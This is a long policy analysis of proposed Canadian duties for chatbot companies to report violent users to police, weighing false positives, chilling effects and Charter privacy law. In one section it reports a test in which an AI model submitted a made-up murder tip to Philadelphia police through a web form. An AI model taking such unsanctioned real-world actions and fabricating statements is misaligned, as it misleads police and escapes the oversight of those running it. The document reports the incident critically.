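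There is no evidence that OpenAI currently reports harmless people in large numbers. Its software and reviewers may be much more accurate than those in the hypothetical example, or its threshold may be much stricter. A stricter threshold is probably a large part of the explanation, since the company decided against reporting the Tumbler Ridge account. The worry about false positives is mainly that a lower legal threshold would add more of them.

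A lower threshold would also require many more reviewers. At ChatGPT's size, software that wrongly flagged 0.1% of users would produce 800,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, seventy people would need about a year to review them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at the company that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. Tired or hurried reviewers could miss real threats, and under a legal deadline they might send doubtful cases to the police to clear the queue.

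### Can anyone tell a threat from a story or a joke?

Dismissing 99% of false alarms is possible only if a careful reader can usually tell what a user intends. Fazl Barez, who researches AI safety at the University of Oxford, said that AI models cannot "reliably" determine whether a conversation is purely hypothetical or likely to lead to harm, according to Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. His examples are a novelist working out a murder plot and a graduate student who studies dangerous pathogens to learn how to control them. Barez was giving his expert opinion and did not provide an error rate.

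He thinks that context can help, but that identifying a credible threat may require reading more of a user's private conversations.

Claiming to write fiction is also an obvious way to hide violent intent, and ChatGPT reportedly suggested it to the shooter. Reviewers will miss some attackers if they clear every story, but treating stories with suspicion will lead them to report some writers.

School monitoring provides rare figures on how such systems perform. An Associated Press investigation in August 2025 obtained data on Gaggle, a service that scans American students' school accounts and has staff check the alerts. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials decided that almost two-thirds were not real problems, and more than 200 of these false alarms came from homework. A success rate of about one in three is much better than one in twelve,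 but Gaggle also looks for self-harm, bullying and other problems that are far more common than planned killings.

Even specialists who can study a person's file have trouble predicting violence. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined studies of risk assessment tools covering 24,827 people, many of them psychiatric patients or offenders. Of those the tools rated moderate or high risk, 41% went on to commit violence. Violence is much rarer among ordinary chatbot users, so if the same tools were applied to everyone on ChatGPT, a far smaller share of the people flagged would go on to commit violence.

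A threat can be clearly worded even when it is unclear whether the user means it. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man said he had been joking. As of 4 September, police had not arrested or charged him, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), which relies on reporting by the San Francisco Standard.

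If the man was telling the truth, he was a false positive, but it is hard to say that Anthropic made a mistake. He had named a weapon and a victim, and nobody has shown that Van Rootselaar did so before her ban. Days later, security guards in Anthropic's lobby stopped a different man who said that an executive would be killed. The delay from Friday to Tuesday is harder to explain, since it seems long for a threat that anyone considered imminent. Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for not publishing the threshold it applied.

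Anthropic told officers that the user "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but did not give them the transcripts, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. The police had only the company's interpretation of the remark and could not check whether it read like a joke. As the supposed victim, the company also had a strong reason to interpret the remark uncharitably. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, sympathized with Anthropic because it could be liable if it kept quiet and a crime followed. But he said that AI companies face growing pressure to "over-disclose", even when they know that some of the people they report should not be targets. Penalizing companies for not reporting would add to that pressure.

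A similar conversation in Florida led to a felony charge. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a woman allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers reported them, and deputies arrested her at home. According to the sheriff, she said she uses AI like a "diary". The Florida law covers written threats of a mass shooting, so a conviction would not necessarily show that she was going to carry one out. Counting arrests or convictions would therefore overstate how often companies identify real attackers.

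In December, Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* described a third case. A man in South Korea had threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a chat, and the company sent his messages and data to the FBI. South Korean police visited him and found no dangerous materials. We can't estimate an error rate from three cases that happened to reach the press, but in all three the user had made an explicit threat. A law with a low threshold would also lead to reports about people whose words were much more ambiguous.

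### The false murder tip in Philadelphia

Claude itself sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July 2026, but the model was not reporting a user and had not misread a conversation.

The tip came from an automated test. Anthropic had told one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to think up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page about an unsolved homicide had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website contained no description of the killer. The tip included no name or contact details.

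Anthropic's instructions had barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The most likely explanation is that the model had been told to complete a task, the page had a form, and no instruction clearly told it to stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such cases under sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted, and describes the real-world impact of the incidents the company had found as "minimal".

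The police did not know about Claude's false tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). They were still angry about the delay. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests (Stan, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, 2026).

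The episode is a good reason not to let a model contact the police without a person's approval, though it isn't evidence of how often companies misjudge their users. A company might be tempted to skip that approval if a law gave it 24 hours to report. The spam filter worked well here, but if AI systems fill tip lines with junk, police will have to filter more aggressively and may then miss a real warning.

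### What a mistaken report can cost

A mistaken report is most serious when it sends armed officers to someone's door. People in mental distress are at particular risk because they may panic, refuse to open the door or fail to follow instructions. In January 2020 an RCMP officer who had come to check on a nursing student in Kelowna, British Columbia, dragged her along a hallway. The officer later pleaded guilty to assault. That June a police officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a wellness check. The officer said she had come at him with a knife.

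These are extreme cases, and most visits end without injury. But in both, the police had come because someone was worried about the woman's safety, whereas officers responding to a report about a possible mass shooter would arrive expecting a gun.

A police visit can also leave a record. In 2014 Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, investigated why American border officials had turned away Canadians with a history of mental illness. She found that Toronto police automatically entered suicide attempts in a national police database that American officials could search. A mistaken chatbot report could cause similar problems unless the law limited how long police kept it and who could see it.

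Young people may suffer most when their words are taken literally. In its investigation, the Associated Press described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who made an offensive joke about killing people while chatting with classmates on a school account. Monitoring software flagged it. Police arrested her that morning, and she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. An adult should have talked to her about what she wrote, but there was no need to jail her.

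Some false reports would be deliberate. After OpenAI described its referral policy in 2025, Futurism raised the possibility that "swatters", people who trick police into raiding someone's home, could impersonate a victim and type violent threats into ChatGPT. The base-rate calculation does not include these reports. Better software would not necessarily help, since the threats would be written to look real. A company would have to check who was using the account, which might mean collecting more identifying information from all users.

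Bad reports also take up police time. The nearest comparison is the American system for reporting child sexual abuse material. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) found that officers were struggling with the volume of reports and often could not tell which ones deserved attention first. Chatbot reports would be harder to sort because they would contain no illegal image, only words that might or might not predict a crime.

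Police can fail to act on even an excellent tip. In January 2018 a caller warned the FBI that Nikolas Cruz had guns, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. The FBI later admitted that it had never passed the information to its Miami office. Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, about six weeks after the call. Large numbers of weak reports would make this kind of failure more likely, so a low reporting threshold could protect fewer people than it appears to.

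A mistake does much less harm if the company responds with something milder than calling the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October plans include giving more cautious answers when a user's recent chats show warning signs, and less detail about past mass attacks whatever the user's age or reason for asking. A history student would get less detail than she wanted, which is annoying but far less serious than a police visit. A low threshold is therefore much easier to defend for these measures than for referrals.

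### Accounts that people have already singled out

Supporters of a reporting duty can reasonably answer this arithmetic by pointing out that OpenAI's software and staff had already singled out the Tumbler Ridge account when the company considered calling the police in June 2025. A duty limited to accounts like that would start from a very small group in which dangerous people are much more common than among users in general.

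In the invented example, only 1 user in a million is planning an attack, but among the users left after human review, 1 in 12 is. A law that applied only after that review would not cover the other 9,999,891 users. Critics who judge such a law by the base rate for all users are using the wrong number. The mass screening would still happen, but OpenAI already does it.

The narrow version also avoids part of the civil liberties objection because it requires no new monitoring. Jenin Younes, an American civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera that compulsory reporting is an especially hard question when companies "don't already screen chats" for threats. She said that forcing them to build a surveillance system was "probably a bridge too far" for her.

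The number of users reported would depend on what triggers the duty. OpenAI closes accounts for many kinds of violent content and does not say how many accounts it closes, so a duty to report every such ban could lead it to report many people who only broke the company's rules. A duty to report only when the company's investigators recommend it would cover far fewer people. Van Rootselaar's account would have qualified if the plaintiffs are right about what the investigators said. But a company could evade that rule by telling its investigators not to put recommendations in writing.

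Fines for failing to report would also make reviewers more reluctant to dismiss doubtful cases. If the reviewers in the example dismissed 90% of the false alarms instead of 99%, the company would report 1,000 harmless people along with the 9 planners. Only about 1 report in 112 would identify a real planner, even though the software and the users were the same. A narrow duty would therefore keep its advantage only if Parliament penalized poor procedures rather than each wrong dismissal.

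## Would users stop confiding in chatbots?

The false-positive calculation depends on users continuing to type what they type now. Some would presumably stop confiding in chatbots once they learned that a company might report them to the police. Lawyers and social scientists call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful speech or searches because they believe someone is watching. Opponents of a reporting duty worry most about people who are frightened by their own violent or suicidal thoughts. If these people stop telling the chatbot about those thoughts, they lose whatever help it offers, and the company's reviewers have no such messages to notice.

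There is good evidence that people tell chatbots things they hide from others. The evidence that a risk of police involvement would stop them is much weaker, because researchers have mostly studied other kinds of surveillance or asked people for their opinions.

### What people tell chatbots now

About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The Next Web reports Pew's figure for emotional support as 10%. Young people confide in chatbots more. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody about it.

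The most useful study of why people confide in chatbots is *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Most were already in therapy or on medication, so a lack of care was not the main explanation. The most common reason, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. But 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One feared being admitted to hospital, which would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's.

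For that fifth of the sample, part of a chatbot's appeal is that telling it something has no consequences, and a reporting duty would threaten that. The participants also ranked six ways a chatbot could respond to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred responses that offered crisis resources or a human contact. Those with two or more signs of high risk, such as active suicidal thoughts or a recent psychiatric admission, had almost no preference between these and responses that kept the conversation going.

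This gives the objection some support, but the scenario was hypothetical and concerned suicide rather than violence against others. None of the responses involved the police. Every participant had used a chatbot for support, so the survey also left out people who already avoid chatbots for fear of the consequences.

People can confide in a chatbot without believing that the chat is private. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. On average, they doubted that their conversations would stay private, and 82% considered those conversations sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT. Each participant also judged 30 short scenarios in which someone obtained their chats. It made no detectable difference to their judgments whether the recipient was a hospital, a technology company or a government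 agency. They objected less when they had given informed consent or the company had removed identifying details, but a police referral is unlikely to involve either.

Supporters of a duty could fairly conclude that vague worries about privacy do not stop people from talking, but many users do not know how exposed they are. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, only 25% knew that courts or police can subpoena AI chats. Among AI users, 32% had told a chatbot something they kept from a friend, relative, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and runs a rival chat service, so it has an interest in alarming people. But if the 25% figure is even roughly right, how openly people talk to chatbots now is a poor guide to what they would do after a well-publicized law.

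### Whether a warning changes what they say

The closest thing to a real test comes from Sona, a mental health chatbot. Before asking about suicidal thoughts, the app told users that a member of its clinical team would phone them if their answers raised safety concerns. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports that 81 of the first 624 users, or 13%, disclosed such thoughts anyway. In a second group, all of whom had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, 133 of 650, or 20%, did.

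So a warning does not silence everyone. But because every user saw it, nobody can tell how many would have disclosed without it. The clinicians reached only 25 of the 81 people in the first group and, in the second, 73 of the 172 who set off an alert at some point. Some people may have been avoiding the call, though many people don't answer unknown numbers. The company behind the chatbot ran the study, and the warning promised a call from a clinician. A warning about police might have had a very different effect.

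People who text a British crisis line may already fear that it will call the police. For *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, Greaves and Colucci (2025) interviewed 13 volunteers and staff at Shout, which supports people by text message. One volunteer said that "there is a fear out there that you're gonna call the police", or an ambulance, or the texter's school. This is one volunteer's impression of what texters feel, but Shout is more like a chatbot than a therapist's office is, because people in distress reach it by typing.

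People seem to become more guarded when they can see their information being shared. In an experiment in *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), participants revealed less about themselves to a robot that shared details of its earlier conversations with other people. Those conversations were fictional, and the researchers offer privacy as only one possible explanation. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), participants used a panel that flagged personal data in their prompts. Several said they had become more careful, and one had started to remove or fake such details.

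A reporting law might affect users less than news of the first arrests under it. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), a mathematical model of when people self-censor, cites research finding that personal legal threats and some kinds of government surveillance caused more self-censorship than statutes did. News of the Florida woman who told deputies she used AI like a diary may already have made some Claude users more cautious, even without a reporting duty.

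### Wikipedia traffic after the Snowden disclosures

The best-known evidence of a chilling effect online comes from Wikipedia traffic. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, exposed PRISM, a secret online surveillance program. Penney (2016) compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics before and after the disclosure. The articles included "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban", according to The Washington Times (2016).

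Traffic fell by nearly 30%, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), or by 20%, according to Common Dreams (2016). The two sources probably compared the months differently. The drop was larger for topics that people in a separate survey considered especially sensitive, as one would expect if readers were afraid.

However, Penney could not ask the readers why they stayed away. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) more cautiously describes the disclosures as having "coincided" with the drop. Interest in terrorism also follows the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing was only two months earlier, so some decline by the summer would have been natural. The effect may also be temporary. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* mentions an earlier study of Google searches in which the dip disappeared after a few months.

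Penney's result applies best to people who use a chatbot to look things up. A novelist who asks how a poison works, or a student who asks how a terrorist group recruits, is doing much the same thing as the Wikipedia readers. In an Epoch Times article on Bill C-34, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms predicts that people will avoid lawful chats about history, literature, extremism and crime, but he gives no figures.

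The finding is harder to apply to someone in distress. A reader loses little by skipping an article about car bombs, but a person who cannot sleep for fear of what he might do has a strong reason to tell someone. The program Snowden revealed was also secret and of unknown reach. Users might find a reporting law less frightening if Parliament told them openly that companies would report only serious threats.

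### Duty-to-warn laws and homicide

Opponents can also cite a study in which a reporting rule seems to have increased homicides. After the *Tarasoff* ruling, American states adopted different rules, at different times, on when therapists must warn others about a dangerous patient. Edwards (2014) used those differences to estimate the rules' effect on homicide. His method, a fixed-effects model, compares each state with itself before and after its law, and uses states whose rules did not change to account for trends that would have occurred anyway. This removes the effect of lasting differences between states, such as one always being more violent than another.

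Edwards found that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%. He suggests that patients who fear exposure may forgo treatment that would have prevented violence. A 2010 draft of the study also proposed that therapists might avoid the most dangerous patients to avoid becoming responsible for them. Behar (2010) reposted that draft's summary in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*, but Edwards's estimate had fallen to 5% by the published version.

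Even 5% is surprisingly large. The United States had about 250 million people in 1990, so an extra 0.4 killings per 100,000 would have meant about 1,000 a year if every state had such a law. It is hard to believe that, under a different law, so many killers would have been in therapy and been stopped by it. States also changed their rules during the crack epidemic and the long fall in crime that followed, both of which reached different states at different times. A fixed-effects model does not automatically remove such local swings in crime. Edwards describes the result as robust, but it would be unwise to base a Canadian law on it.

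Therapists are only loosely comparable to chatbots. A therapist can treat a violent patient for months, but nobody has shown that a chatbot prevents violence. People may also confide in a chatbot for different reasons. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher quoted in UWM's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, says they are more likely to do so "precisely because they know it isn't human". They might react strongly on learning that a human could read the chat and call the police, or they might forget, since they never see that person.

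The draft's point about therapists may apply better to chatbots. A company that is liable for every threat it hears has a reason to avoid hearing them. It could close accounts at the first mention of violence or make its chatbot change the subject, and then even users who were willing to confide in the chatbot couldn't.

### Who would bear the cost

People in crisis have the most to lose, including many whom a well-drafted law would never cover. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may have unwanted thoughts of hurting a child and no wish to act on them. A suicidal person may not know that OpenAI has treated self-harm differently from threats to others.

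Users would struggle to find out what could get them reported to the police. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, read 27 public documents from six American AI companies. None of the companies disclosed the specific facts that decide a referral, or whether it would tell the user afterwards. The researchers recommend that companies make police referrals only for risks to other people, partly because fear of coercive intervention can lead suicidal people to hide their thoughts even from clinicians.

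How much these users would lose depends on whether the chatbot was helping. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 74.8% said their conversations were often or very often helpful. Yet 54% of respondents, and two-thirds of those with active suicidal thoughts, had seen a chatbot normalize harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to others or reinforce an unfounded belief. Some of them might be better off talking to a person. But AI was the only support used by 16.3% of the sample, most of whom had been suicidal in the past year, and they might tell nobody if they stopped confiding in it.

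The harm could also fall more heavily on groups with reason to distrust the police. McBain and colleagues found that, among young people who asked chatbots for mental health advice, Black respondents had more than five times the odds of white respondents of doing so at least monthly, though that estimate rests on only 16 Black users and is very imprecise. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) describes workshops in which participants wanted to tell chatbots about their backgrounds so that the advice would fit their lives, and relatively few raised privacy. These studies suggest that some young people of colour would lose a good deal if they stopped confiding in chatbots, but neither tested whether a police reporting rule would make them stop.

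### Moving to chatbots that nobody monitors

Users who still want to confide in a chatbot could switch to a different one, and some already choose a chatbot for its privacy. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) used Claude for almost all mental health conversations, citing ChatGPT's reputation and Anthropic's better data protection. But Anthropic also reports users to the police, so the police could still receive those conversations. DuckDuckGo offers anonymous access to several companies' models, and people with some technical skill can run a model at home.

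Nobody knows how many users would leave. In Malwarebytes' *90% of people don't trust AI with their data*, 43% of respondents said they had stopped using ChatGPT over privacy concerns. In Exploding Topics' *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public*, 65.8% said such concerns would not make them use AI less. Malwarebytes sells security products, and people's reports of their own habits are unreliable. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* reports that many people were outraged when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might refer users to the police. Two months after the disclosure, ChatGPT had about twice as many weekly users as earlier that year, though users may have stopped discussing certain subjects without leaving.

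After OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, she opened another ChatGPT account. If the published chats are genuine, she learned there to present violence as fiction. This is only one case, but it suggests that some dangerous users would keep using chatbots and disguise what they write.

In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, law professor Theodore Christakis (2026) proposes that the large companies themselves offer a private "Sealed Mode" for people who use chatbots in place of doctors and other confidential advisers. It would address the lack of limits on insiders' access to such chats. This could keep worried users on a mainstream service, but reviewers could not report chats they were unable to read, so Parliament would have to decide whether a reporting duty applied to that mode.

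### Would an open rule reassure people?

Supporters of mandatory reporting reply that companies already scan conversations and say so. OpenAI has published its policy, but few people read company blog posts. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that only Google's Gemini puts a prominent warning about human reviewers in its interface. Much of the chilling effect of existing practice may therefore not have happened yet, and news coverage could cause it even if Parliament does nothing.

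A high, published threshold for police reports might reduce users' reluctance to confide. In *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 768 college students read about an imaginary university chatbot. Those whose version included a privacy assurance rated its protection of their data much higher, by about 0.9 standard deviations. But the assurance promised that the chatbot would collect little data and protect what it collected, and a notice about calling the police might have the opposite effect. The study also measured students' impressions, not what they would type.

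A company could fairly easily learn more by randomly showing some users a plain notice of its reporting threshold and comparing how often they and other users bring up distress or violence. Participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues rated the importance of openness about the limits of privacy at 4.34 out of 5, so many vulnerable users would probably welcome the notice, even if it made them less candid.

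A blunt reply is that a law ought to deter people who are planning violence. If a would-be attacker stops using ChatGPT, he loses a source of advice and perhaps of encouragement. But he also becomes harder to find, and police could lose a warning they might have acted on. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how often chatbots help attackers and how often referrals stop them, and companies have published too little to settle either question. The much larger number of users who are only angry, ill or curious would also fear being reported, even though they are not planning violence.

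## Would compulsory reporting respect the Charter and privacy law?

Canadian law already lets a company report a dangerous user to the police, at least in some circumstances. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms binds governments but not private companies, so when OpenAI chooses to hand over a conversation, the main legal limit is privacy law. If Parliament made such reports compulsory, that requirement would also have to comply with section 8 of the Charter, which protects people against unreasonable search or seizure.

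### When a company may already call the police

A business in Canada normally needs a person's consent before it discloses personal information. Section 7 of the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), known as PIPEDA, lists the exceptions. Three of them could cover a chatbot company that contacts the police.

| Exception | Condition | Must the company tell the user? |
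|---|---|---|
| Emergency, 7(3)(e) | The recipient needs the information because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security | Yes, in writing and without delay, if the user is alive |
| Suspected offence, 7(3)(d) | The company acts on its own initiative and has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a breach of the law that has happened, is happening or is about to happen | No |
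| Legal requirement, 7(3)(i) | Another law requires the disclosure | No |

The notice rules oddly require a company that reports an emergency to write promptly to the user it has just described as dangerous. The company need not notify the user if it reports the same messages as evidence of an offence, so its lawyers would probably prefer that exception whenever it applies.

The first two exceptions may not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. A killing eight months away is hard to call an emergency, and the offence exception covers a future crime only if it is "about to be committed". That exception also covers past offences, but writing a violent scenario is not normally a crime, and Canada's offence of uttering threats does not clearly apply to words typed to software.

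Still, OpenAI would have had a good argument for calling the police. It told BetaKit that it had banned the account for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities". A company that believes this about a user is close to having reasonable grounds to believe that a crime is coming. The argument would be stronger if OpenAI's investigators also concluded that the threat was credible, as the plaintiffs allege.

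OpenAI's own letter also supports this view. In February 2026, O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account to police. OpenAI had changed its policy since June 2025, but Parliament had last amended PIPEDA in March 2025, so the same privacy rules applied on both dates. If the referral would have been lawful in February, it would also have been lawful in June, before the shooting.

PIPEDA therefore probably did not force OpenAI to stay silent, though a cautious lawyer could have found reasons to hesitate. Parliament could remove those reasons without compelling anyone to report, for example by letting companies disclose a serious risk of violence that is not yet an emergency. That would help a company that wants to call the police but fears a privacy complaint, though it would not get a company to call if it prefers not to.

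A duty to report would also loosen some of PIPEDA's other limits. Companies could rely on the third exception, which does not require them to notify the user, and could collect personal information without consent to make a report the law requires. By contrast, when a company investigates a suspected offence for its own purposes, it can collect information without consent only if doing so is reasonable for the investigation and asking for consent would likely compromise the information. PIPEDA's general rule that a company's purposes must be appropriate would still apply, but Parliament would need to write specific limits on notice and collection into the reporting law.

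Bill C-36, which Solomon introduced on 15 June 2026, would replace this part of PIPEDA with a new privacy act, according to the law firm Fasken's bulletin *Bill C-36* (2026). Two earlier attempts at the same reform failed to pass in Parliament.

### Do users have a right to privacy in a chat?

Courts applying section 8 first ask whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, then whether the state carried out a search or seizure, and finally whether the search was reasonable.

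The Supreme Court of Canada has recognized privacy interests broadly at the first stage. In *R. v. Marakah* (2017), police found text messages about illegal gun sales on the recipient's phone. The court held that the sender could still have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the messages, even though he no longer controlled them. A chatbot user has similarly little control over a conversation stored on a company's servers. The user's claim may even be stronger, because Marakah had sent his messages to another person who could have shown them to anyone.

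*R. v. Bykovets* (2024) extended this protection to IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. An IP address does not name anyone, but the majority reasoned that it can lead police to a great deal of someone's private life online. A report that gave only an account number and an IP address could therefore still raise a section 8 issue.

Neither case concerned a chatbot, and the court does not protect every written exchange. In *R. v. Mills* (2019), it found that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in messages he sent to a police officer posing as a 14-year-old girl. But that result depended on the kind of relationship he believed he was in, between an adult and a child he did not know. People use chatbots to discuss their health, their marriages and their worst thoughts, and section 8 protects that sort of information most strongly.

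OpenAI could reply that its users have agreed to this, since it states in its published policies that staff may review conversations and refer some of them to police. The closest answer is *R. v. Cole* (2012), a case about a teacher who used a laptop provided by his school board. The board claimed in its policy to own the data on its equipment. A technician found nude photographs of a student on the laptop, and the board gave it to the police, who searched it without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the policy had reduced the teacher's expectation of privacy but not eliminated it, and that the board could not consent to the police search on his behalf.

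Terms of service would probably have a similar effect. They make it harder for a user to complain that OpenAI read a flagged conversation, but they do not give the police unlimited access to it. The court decides whether an expectation of privacy is reasonable partly by asking how much privacy people should have in a free society. If this depended only on the terms users accepted, a company could remove the right for millions of people by adding a paragraph that few of them read.

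### Would a company that must report be acting for the state?

*R. v. Duarte* (1990) distinguished the risk people always run that a listener will repeat what they say from the risk that the state is secretly recording them. Police had wired an informer's apartment with his consent, but the court held that they still needed a warrant. A chatbot company that reports a user voluntarily resembles the listener who repeats a conversation, while one that searches and reports because Parliament requires it looks more like the police recording in *Duarte*.

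In a second report for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, on Bill C-34, Hannaford (2026) argues that *Duarte* bars the government from using intermediaries to obtain what it could not legally obtain itself. This goes slightly further than the case does, because the police in *Duarte* arranged the recording themselves and targeted particular people. But Hannaford is still right that the state cannot avoid section 8 by having someone else do the listening.

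*R. v. Spencer* (2014) applied a similar idea to internet companies. Police had asked a provider for the name behind an IP address linked to child sexual abuse images, and the provider supplied it without a court order. The court held that the request itself was a search, even though the company complied willingly. Spencer's conviction stood because the court admitted the evidence anyway.

In a referral, the police have not asked for anything. In *R. v. Buhay* (2003), security guards at a Winnipeg bus depot looked inside a rented locker, found marijuana and called the police. The Supreme Court held that the guards were not agents of the state, because they would have done the same without police involvement. But the officers who then took the marijuana without a warrant had carried out their own seizure, and the court excluded the evidence.

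*Buhay* suggests that OpenAI's voluntary scanning falls outside the Charter, while police handling of the results may not. Courts have not settled how far the Charter limits that handling. In *R. v. Orlandis-Habsburgo* (2017), Ontario's Court of Appeal doubted that police should have to refuse documents from a whistleblower who offers them unprompted. It nevertheless applied section 8 because an electricity company and the police had worked together to share customers' usage data. OpenAI's promised direct contact with the RCMP could raise the same issue. A phone number for emergencies is probably harmless, but regular discussions about which users interest the police would make the company look more like a partner in an investigation.

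Compulsion makes the state's role much clearer. If a company sends a conversation to police only because a reporting law requires it, Parliament caused the disclosure. A court might not need to decide whether the company was a state agent. In *McKinlay Transport* (1990), the Supreme Court treated an official demand for tax documents as a seizure, although it found the seizure reasonable. A law that orders companies to send private conversations to police could count as a seizure for the same reason.

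However, whether the state would compel the scanning as well as the report depends on the duty it imposes. If a company had to report only dangers its staff had already noticed, the state would compel only the report, since the company would have chosen to scan and read users' messages. A duty to monitor every user would compel the scanning too. Critics who call reporting companies deputies of the police are therefore partly right about the narrow duty and almost entirely right about the broad one.

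### Could an emergency exception save a narrow duty?

The government could concede that compulsory reporting is a seizure and argue that it is reasonable. It would start at a disadvantage because *Hunter v. Southam* (1984) established that a search without prior authorization, usually a warrant from a judge, is presumed to be unreasonable. Under a reporting duty, a company employee would make the decision that a judge normally makes, perhaps about someone who had committed no crime.

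Emergencies are the best-established exception. In committee evidence on openparliament.ca, a witness explained that *Spencer* still lets companies lawfully disclose information to police without a warrant on three grounds: urgent circumstances, a reasonable law, and existing common law police powers. A reporting statute would rely mainly on the second ground, but judges would be more likely to find it reasonable if it also kept closely to urgent circumstances.

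*R. v. Tse* (2012) suggests how they might assess it. During a suspected kidnapping, police tapped phones without a warrant under an emergency section of the Criminal Code. The Supreme Court accepted that Parliament could allow this to prevent serious and imminent harm when there was no time to get a warrant. But it struck the section down because it didn't require police to notify people whose calls they had intercepted.

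A narrow reporting duty could borrow this structure. It would apply only to serious and imminent danger, and someone would have to tell the user once the investigation allowed it. The government could also argue that the police cannot get a warrant at all at this stage, since they do not yet know that the conversation exists. That argument justifies a short first report, but not handing over months of messages, because officers could ask a judge for those once they had the report.

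*Tse* is an imperfect match because trained officers decided whether an emergency existed in that case. A chatbot reviewer may be overworked, live in another country, and worry about a fine for failing to report. A court could reasonably want some check on reviewers' decisions, such as an independent body that audits a sample of reports.

Laidlaw told 620 CKRM that the government would have to draft a reporting law narrowly to protect users' privacy. A law that covered only imminent violence would be fairly easy to defend under the Charter, but one that dropped that requirement to cover accounts like Van Rootselaar's would lose much of its justification as an emergency measure. Under the broader reading of "imminent" in *Smith v. Jones*, a law could also cover a credible and serious plan whose date is unknown. A law that covered disturbing fantasies with no sign of a plan would be much harder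 to defend.

A duty to scan everyone would be even harder to defend, because it would mean searching millions of people without any reason to suspect them. If a court found such a law unreasonable under section 8, the government could still argue under section 1 of the Charter that it was a justified limit on the right. That argument seldom works for searches, since a court that has found a search unreasonable is unlikely to find it justified.

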